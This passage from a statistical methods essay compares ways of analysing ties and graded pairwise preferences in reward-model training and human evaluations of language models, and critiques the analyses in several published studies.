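| Drop ties | 74% | 1.03 |
| Split ties | 69% | 0.79 |
| Rao–Kupper | 58%, with 21% ties | 0.84 |
| Davidson | 58%, with 21% ties | 1.03 |

All four treatments put B ahead, but a study that drops ties will report a larger lead than one that splits them, even from the same data. Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models, splits ties, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* accepts splitting ties to estimate strengths but not probabilities, because half-wins break the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that every comparison has one winner.

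Modelling ties does not always improve the fit. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) found that Davidson's model fitted clearly worse than simpler treatments of ties. But the ties in that study came partly from a rule that counted negligible differences in algorithms' scores as ties, so the result may not apply to human raters.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, question what ties mean. They used three sets of arena votes, 160,000 in all, of which 30–40% were draws. Working through the votes in order, they predicted each result from the ratings so far and then updated the ratings. Leaving ratings unchanged after a draw improved prediction accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3.0%, depending on the rating system. Ignoring an equal number of randomly chosen votes didn't help.

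Ties were 37% more likely on prompts that GPT-4.1 had rated as very easy and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect, with even the most unequal pairs only 4% to 11% less likely to tie. This is evidence against both tie models when each system has a single strength, since both assume that ties become rarer as strengths diverge. It also suggests that a tie often reflects the prompt. Dropping ties may therefore be a reasonable way to rank systems, but a developer should still report how many there were, because they show how often users would not notice the difference.

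### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A *reward model* scores responses. Developers usually build one by replacing the last layer of a language model with a layer that outputs a single number. They then use the scores to train another language model to produce responses that score highly.

To train the reward model on wins and losses, the developer takes the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other, here called s, and minimises the loss

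−log σ(s)

which is the Bradley–Terry model's negative log-likelihood. If the preferred response is one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it is one point behind, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model to raise s, with a push of 1 − σ(s), so it makes large changes when the model has the order wrong and small ones when the order is already clear.

This loss cannot represent a tie. Chen and colleagues studied how this affects direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the same loss to the language model without a separate reward model. Adding near-equal pairs and labelling one response in each as the winner made translations and summaries worse. Using the Rao–Kupper or Davidson probabilities prevented this decline. However, an automatic measure or a trained model chose the near-equal pairs, so the experiment did not test ties declared by people. *Reward Learning From Preference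 With Ties* (2024), which argues that ignoring ties biases the estimated strength of preference, also lacked human-labelled ties.

### Adding grades to the loss

Developers have used three ad hoc ways to include grades:

- **Margin:** −log σ(s − m), with m = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The preferred response has to be further ahead to achieve the same loss.
- **Scaled:** −m × log σ(s), with the same values of m. This is equivalent to including a "much better" pair three times.
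- **Soft label:** −p × log σ(s) − (1 − p) × log σ(−s), with p = 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, for example. The grade becomes a probability that the preferred response is really better.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that somebody has to choose these numbers by hand and that no account of how people assign grades lies behind them. They use the cumulative model instead, with s as the location:

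−log[σ(upper threshold − s) − σ(lower threshold − s)]

The two thresholds are the boundaries of the grade the rater gave, and training estimates them together with the scores. This is an ordinal mixed model without random effects and with a neural network in place of a single coefficient. Afsharrad and colleagues also penalise large thresholds, because otherwise a model that had sorted every training pair correctly could keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores and thresholds by the same factor.

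The losses differ most when the preferred response already scores much higher than the other. The table gives each loss's push on s at s = 2, with ordinal thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. A positive push widens the score gap, and a negative one narrows it.

| Loss | "Slightly better" | "Much better" |
|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Margin | +0.27 | +0.73 |
| Scaled | +0.12 | +0.36 |
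| Soft label | −0.13 | +0.07 |
| Ordinal | −0.44 | +0.62 |

Under the first three losses, a slight preference pushes the gap wider, however wide it already is. Only the soft-label and ordinal losses treat "slightly better" as evidence that the gap is small.

### Tests on reward models

Wang and colleagues compared three of these losses on 6,766 pairs with human grades. They tested each resulting model on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs in which the better response is known. The plain loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. Using the grades therefore helped a little with the scaled loss but not with the margin loss. They kept the scaled loss for HelpSteer3-Preference.

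Liu and colleagues varied the number of grades. Their 80,000 pairs had only win-or-loss labels, so they used a large reward model to estimate the probability that each response was better and generated coarser labels from it. With a probability of 0.8 and three grades, for example, a pair became a tie 40% of the time and a win 60% of the time. They then trained two small models with the soft-label loss, five times for each kind of label. These are the average accuracies on RewardBench:

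| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie. But the method assumes that a grade equals, on average, the share of people who prefer the response, and the simulation guaranteed that this was true. Real grades may not work this way, since everyone may prefer a response with one fewer typo but grade it only slightly better. The experiment shows that finer labels help if they measure popularity without bias, but it did not test whether human grades do.

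Liu and colleagues also replaced some of the decisive labels with ties, keeping the total at 32,768 pairs. Accuracy was 76.6% for Llama with no ties and 77.5% with 75% ties. For Gemma, it was 83.2% and 82.4%. Either the ties were informative or the remaining 8,000 or so decisive pairs were enough. A run on the decisive pairs alone would have distinguished the two explanations.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human grades from each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They tested the models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, for 12 comparisons in total. The ordinal loss with symmetric thresholds beat all three ad hoc losses in seven of these. It averaged 71.1% across all 12, against 69.4% for the scaled loss, 69.1% for the margin loss and 66.8% for soft labels.

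That lead is small given that it comes from single training runs. In a separate robustness test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved a growing share of the training grades up or down by one. RewardBench accuracy was 84.3% with no changes, 80.8% with three-quarters of the grades changed and 84.6% with all of them changed. These differences follow no pattern, which suggests that chance alone could produce gaps of two or three points. They may also mean that a benchmark that measures only whether a model picks the better response is a poor test of whether grades add anything.

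The main results do not include a plain win-or-loss baseline, but the error analysis does. On RewardBench, the model trained with the ordinal loss made 282 mistakes, and the model trained with the plain loss made 433. The average mistake was also 87% smaller with the ordinal loss, but this figure is hard to interpret because the penalty on thresholds limits the scale of the ordinal model's scores, and nothing similar limits the scale of the other model's scores.

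On 448 new pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The best results from the ad hoc losses, with thresholds added after training, were 16.1% and 48.7%. These were weak competitors, because always answering "about the same" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one grade about 55% of the time, judging by the whole dataset. Many of the "about the same" grades are averages of raters who disagreed.

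### One set of thresholds for all raters

Both papers convert grades in the same way for every rater, so a rater who readily says "much better" has more influence on the result. Suppose two raters disagree about a pair with equally strong feelings, but one answers "B much better" and the other "A slightly better". Counting wins gives a draw. The scaled loss is lowest when B is 1.1 points ahead, as if three-quarters of people preferred it. The ordinal loss, with the thresholds above, puts B 1.2 points ahead.

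Over a dataset, a rater whose thresholds lie half as far from zero as a typical rater's would have about 49% more total weight under the scaled loss, despite having identical preferences. The same rater would still have about 13% more votes after the analyst reduced the grades to wins and losses and dropped ties, because they declare fewer ties.

The robustness test does not address this problem. Afsharrad and colleagues describe the one-grade changes as systematic, but they chose the direction at random for each label, so the changes largely cancel out across each rater's labels. A better test would give some simulated raters consistently narrow thresholds and link them to one side of a disagreement.

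Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This gives everyone equal influence but also removes real differences in how much people care. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. A shared definition could make raters' thresholds more similar, but raters would be guessing other people's opinions instead of giving their own. Estimating each rater's thresholds with shrinkage, as described earlier, seems the better option, but it requires individual grades, and the HelpSteer2 labels are averages.

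### When scoring beats comparing

Comparison can itself discard information. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks with 100 crowd workers each. Workers were randomly assigned either to estimate numbers or to pick the larger of two. To make the two groups comparable, the study converted the estimates into comparisons and counted how many were wrong. Taglines and search results have no right answer, so the figures for those tasks show how often workers disagreed.

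| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
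| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons were more accurate and faster on every task. But a single comparison carries less information than a number, so Shah and colleagues also tried to recover the true values on three tasks, using five workers at a time. Comparing gave a much lower squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat lower one for pitch (0.444 against 0.508). Scoring had a slightly lower error for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), because comparing didn't reduce the noise enough to make up for the lost detail. Comparing still recovered the order of the items better on all three tasks.

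Shah and colleagues advise running a small pilot of both formats on items with known answers, and using comparisons only if they reduce the noise enough. Their results also show that asking for a choice is different from collecting richer answers and reducing them later. They didn't test graded comparisons, which fall between the two formats, so a plain choice may be quicker and less noisy than a seven-grade one. A team could test this by randomly assigning raters to plain or seven-grade choices and including hidden repeats in both groups.

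## Published studies analysed in more than one way

Some researchers publish several analyses of the same judgments, so readers can check how often the choice of analysis changes a conclusion. The conclusion changed most clearly between the September and November versions of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of short stories.

### Seven readers and 60 pairs of stories

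The study tested whether reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, write better fiction. For each of 20 premises, the researchers generated three pairs of stories. One pair compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. The other two compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 chose how long to reason in one of these pairs (auto) and used a high reasoning setting in the other.

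Seven students from English and psychology departments read all 60 pairs without knowing which model had written which story. For each pair they chose the better story on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and then overall, with no ties allowed. Their 2,520 choices gave 18 results (six questions for each of three match-ups), each based on 140 choices.

The researchers analysed every result with a logistic mixed model that had a random intercept for each reader and each pair. They also ran two bootstraps, one that redrew the pairs and kept the same seven readers, and one that redrew the readers and kept the same pairs. These are the numbers of significant results:

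| Analysis | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed model | 11 | 5 |
| Redrawing pairs | 10 | 10 |
| Redrawing readers | 5 | 5 |

Redrawing pairs tests whether a result extends to new stories, and redrawing readers tests whether it extends to new readers. The readers disagreed a lot. Reader 1 preferred GPT-5 (auto) to GPT-4o in 30% of pairs, while reader 7 preferred it in 90%. Redrawing only the pairs keeps both readers in every sample, so the uncertainty doesn't include their disagreement.

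There were also far fewer readers than pairs. Across the 18 results, the median variance on the logit scale was 0.38 between readers and 0.28 between pairs. Dividing these variances by the numbers of readers (seven) and pairs (20) gives 0.054 and 0.014, so readers contributed about four times as much uncertainty to a typical result as pairs did.

### Why the mixed model's results changed

In the September version, a mixed model that allowed for both readers and pairs gave 11 significant results. These were the ten from a bootstrap that allowed only for pairs, plus one more, although the mixed model should be the stricter method.

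The preference rates are identical in the two versions, and so is the model's formula. The November version specifies maximum likelihood and intervals based on the likelihood, while the September version gives no fitting method. The readers' individual rates, which the September version includes for GPT-5 (auto), show which version to trust. Overall, the seven readers chose GPT-5 in 30%, 55%, 55%, 50%, 60%, 80% and 90% of pairs. These rates average 60%, and a t-test on them needs no mixed model:

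| Analysis of the 60% preference for GPT-5 (auto) | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 140 votes treated as independent | 52% to 68% |
| Mixed model, September | 53% to 70% |
| Mixed model, November | 43% to 78% |
| t-test on the seven readers' rates | 42% to 78% |

The September interval is about as narrow as it would be if 140 different people had voted, so the September fit can't have properly accounted for differences between readers. The t-test result, t(6) = 1.34, p ≈ 0.23, supports the November version.

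With the wider intervals, six results were no longer significant, including both overall preferences for GPT-5, but none of the estimates changed. The researchers had also used a panel of language models as a judge, and it favoured the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs. Their conclusion that the panel favoured this model more often than the readers did still held, because the panel's rate was above the readers' wider interval in 17 of the 18 results.

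Even the count of five significant results may be too high. One has an interval that starts at 50.1%, and correcting for having only seven readers would probably make it non-significant. The researchers also did not adjust for testing 18 results, of which about one would reach significance by chance if readers had no preferences. For GPT-5 (auto), t-tests on the readers' rates give p-values of about 0.014 for emotional impact and 0.015 for empathy, the same two results that are significant in the November model. Neither meets the Bonferroni threshold of about 0.003 (0.05 divided by the 18 tests).

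The November version estimates that the study could detect a preference of about 63% in a single match-up, but that calculation accounts only for variation between pairs. If it also accounted for how much the seven readers differ, the smallest detectable preference would be roughly 75%.

### A linear model and rank-based tests that agree

August, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Audience*, studied how people respond to plain-language summaries of scientific papers. In the first of three experiments, a science writer prepared versions for high school students and for college-educated adults, and took sentences from the papers themselves for a version aimed at researchers. Each of 199 crowd workers read three summaries, one of each kind, and rated them from 1 to 5. A linear mixed model with random effects for participants and papers gave these advantages for the simplest version over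 the most complex:

| Rating | All participants | Participants new to the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 0.89 (p < 0.0001) | 1.49 (p < 0.0001) |
| Confident of understanding it | 0.59 (p < 0.0001) | 1.16 (p < 0.0001) |
| Interesting | 0.38 (p = 0.018) | 0.94 (p < 0.0001) |

Because the ratings were ordinal, August and colleagues also ran non-parametric tests, and report similar p-values and the same findings. The differences were so large that the choice of test was unlikely to change the findings. The overall result for interest was the most likely to lose significance, since a modest change could have moved its p-value from 0.018 to above 0.05.

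The agreement provides less support for the study's main conclusion, that simple summaries help people who know little about a topic but not people who know more. That conclusion depends on comparing the benefit of simple summaries between the two groups. Participants who knew more gave higher ratings to every version, so a better summary had less room to raise their ratings. Suppose the thresholds between the five grades are at ±0.5 and ±1.5 on a logit scale. An improvement of one unit on that scale raises the average rating from 3.0 to 3.7 in the middle, but only from 4.3 to 4.7 near the top. Using ranks doesn't solve this, because all answers at the top grade are tied, however strongly participants felt.

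The most knowledgeable group was also small. Only 26 of the 597 familiarity ratings were a 4, and none was a 5. Any test could easily give a non-significant result in that group even if there were a real difference.

### Bakker and colleagues' consensus statements

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write statements that a divided group could accept. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits. They then rated their agreement with several machine-written statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

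The final system generated 16 statements and used a reward model to select the one that the group would probably like most. Bakker and colleagues compared it with the same trained model without the selection step, and with an untrained model that saw either three examples or none. They analysed the ratings with an ordinal mixed model in which participants and questions each had random intercepts and random slopes for the system. This is the maximal structure for participants and questions, and it supports conclusions about new participants and new questions. The coefficients are on a logit scale:

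| Comparison | Topics like those in training | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Final system over no selection | 0.12 (p = 0.011) | 0.26 (p = 0.0002) |
| No selection over untrained with examples | 0.40 (p < 0.001) | 0.35 (p < 0.001) |
| Untrained with examples over untrained without | 0.05 (p = 0.34) | 0.17 (p = 0.16) |

So both training and selection helped, while giving the untrained model examples had no detectable effect. The last figure is doubtful, however. Its standard error of 0.089 implies a test statistic of 1.9 and a p-value of about 0.06, but the reported statistic is 1.4. At least one of the numbers must be a misprint. Readers can detect this only because Bakker and colleagues published the coefficient, the standard error and the test statistic.

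The benefit of selection can look small or fairly large depending on how the same ratings are analysed. If a typical participant had a 50% chance of at least agreeing with a statement from the system without selection, a coefficient of 0.12 would raise that chance to 53%. The final system beat the one without selection in roughly 59% of comparisons between group averages. Both figures are valid, but only the first describes what one person would notice. The second excludes ties and counts any lead as a win, however small, and averaging over a group removes much of the noise in individual ratings.

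Bakker and colleagues also compared group medians instead of means and reached the same conclusions. They had the system select statements by the group's average predicted agreement, its lowest predicted agreement, or a compromise between the two. They expected each method to do best on the measure it used for selection, but reported that none did. The only clear difference contradicted their prediction, because selecting by the average produced higher minimum agreement than selecting by the minimum.

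The exclusion rule used by Bakker and colleagues may matter more than the choice between means and medians. Participants rated every statement twice, and the study kept only those whose two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa (an agreement coefficient that, like alpha, corrects for chance) of at least 0.6. This removed 31% of the participants in the evaluations. The rule can remove people who see little difference between statements, even though it doesn't refer to any system. Suppose someone answers "agree" to 18 of 20 statements both times, but changes one of the others from "agree" to "strongly agree" and the other from "strongly agree" to "agree". That person is highly consistent but has a kappa of about −0.05. Removing such people could make the differences between systems look larger.

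### LearnLM's comparisons of tutors

The *LearnLM* team used a simpler model for graded comparisons. Experts reviewed conversations based on 49 teaching scenarios, and the team analysed their grades with Bayesian linear regressions that had random effects for experts and scenarios. The priors were weak, centred on the middle of the scale, and the same for every system.

On average, the experts preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by 31%, to Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13% and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11%. If 100% means that every expert chose "much better", these averages equal 0.93, 0.39 and 0.33 of a grade, so even the largest is just short of "slightly better".

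An ordinal model would be unlikely to reverse any of these preferences, because the scale is symmetric and the team randomised the order of the tutors. The lack of a term for the pair of conversations matters more. About three experts reviewed each pair, so anything peculiar to it, such as a tutor's lucky explanation, could affect all their ratings. The random effect for scenario can't capture this, because each scenario had about 24 pairs. If pairs accounted for 30% of the remaining variance, the standard errors should be about a quarter larger. Bakker and colleagues' model has no term for individual statements either, but most of their questions went to only one or two groups, so the question effects absorb much of that variation.

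Changing the raters affected the *LearnLM* results more than changing the statistical model probably would have. The people who had played the students also compared the tutors. They preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, but had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Gemini or Claude. They supplied only about a third as many comparisons as the reviewers, which may partly explain why the two groups' results differed. They may also have valued different things because they had taken part in the conversations.

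In a smaller study of medical teaching, the treatment of ties affected how strong the preference looked. Eighteen medical students compared LearnLM with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their average grades showed no decisive preference, though they leaned towards LearnLM by 9.9% on how enjoyable the tutor was. When the team left out ties and counted only which tutor each student preferred, a strong majority favoured LearnLM on enjoyment.

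### What changed, and how often

Several studies from earlier sections also allow two analyses of the same data to be compared:

| Study | Analyses compared | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Story study | two fits of the same mixed model | 6 of 18 results lost significance |
| August and colleagues | linear and non-parametric | no findings |
| Bakker and colleagues | group means and medians | no main conclusions |
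| *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* | linear and ordinal | no conclusions |
| *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* | linear and ordinal | one interaction became significant |
| PRISM-X | adjusting for failed replies and dropping them | one gap shrank from 1.46 to 0.9 points and lost significance |
| Virtual reality study, reanalysed by Syiem and Velloso | ANOVA and ordinal | two of 27 comparisons became significant |

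In four of the seven studies, at least one result gained or lost significance. Only PRISM-X shows a clear change in the size of an effect on the same scale, and none reports a reversal in direction. Reversals are possible, as with Liddell and Kruschke's two films, but they seem to be much rarer than changes in significance.

The choice between linear and ordinal models also mattered less than the treatment of raters, and mostly changed p-values that were already near 0.05. The preference for GPT-5 was significant when the analysis ignored differences between readers, but had a p-value of about 0.23 when it allowed for them. The same mistake produced the many false positives in Steen and Markert's simulated studies.

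Seven studies can't establish how often a second analysis changes the result, partly because they are a selected sample. Researchers have good reason to report a second analysis that agrees with the first. If it disagrees, they may replace the first analysis or leave the second one out. Published robustness checks therefore probably overstate agreement. Reanalyses by outsiders may be biased the other way, because a changed result is more interesting to publish. Applying the same set of analyses to a random sample of studies with public data would give a fairer estimate.

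### Preregistration and reporting several analyses

Selective reporting also raises the false-positive rate within a study. If an analyst runs two very similar tests, whose statistics correlate at 0.95, and reports whichever is significant, the rate rises only from 5% to about 6%. If the analyst instead asks six unrelated survey questions and reports the most significant result, it rises to about 26%. Answers to related questions are correlated, so the real figure would usually be lower, but choosing among outcomes still raises the rate far more than choosing between a t-test and a rank test.

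In a preregistration, researchers publish their plan before they collect or see the data. For graded preferences, the plan should specify the main survey question, the population of raters and prompts, how to treat ties and failed replies, when to exclude raters, and the order in which to simplify a model that won't fit. Researchers can still make changes later, but readers can see that those changes were not in the original plan.

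A preregistered plan should include the analysis code as well as the formula, and the code should be tested on simulated data with no true preference. Both versions of the story study used the same formula, so a preregistration that contained only the formula would have permitted either 11 significant results or five. A test with seven simulated readers who differed as much as the real ones would have shown that the September fit detected nonexistent preferences far too often.

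Researchers can also report every defensible analysis, which is sometimes called a *multiverse analysis*. This is most useful when several choices are reasonable, such as whether to keep raters who finished unusually fast. Researchers should not decide a conclusion by counting the analyses that support it. In the story study, redrawing pairs gives ten significant results and redrawing readers gives five, but the two analyses answer different questions, and averaging them would answer neither. Researchers should group analyses only if they estimate the same quantity for the same population, and should leave out any analysis with a known error.
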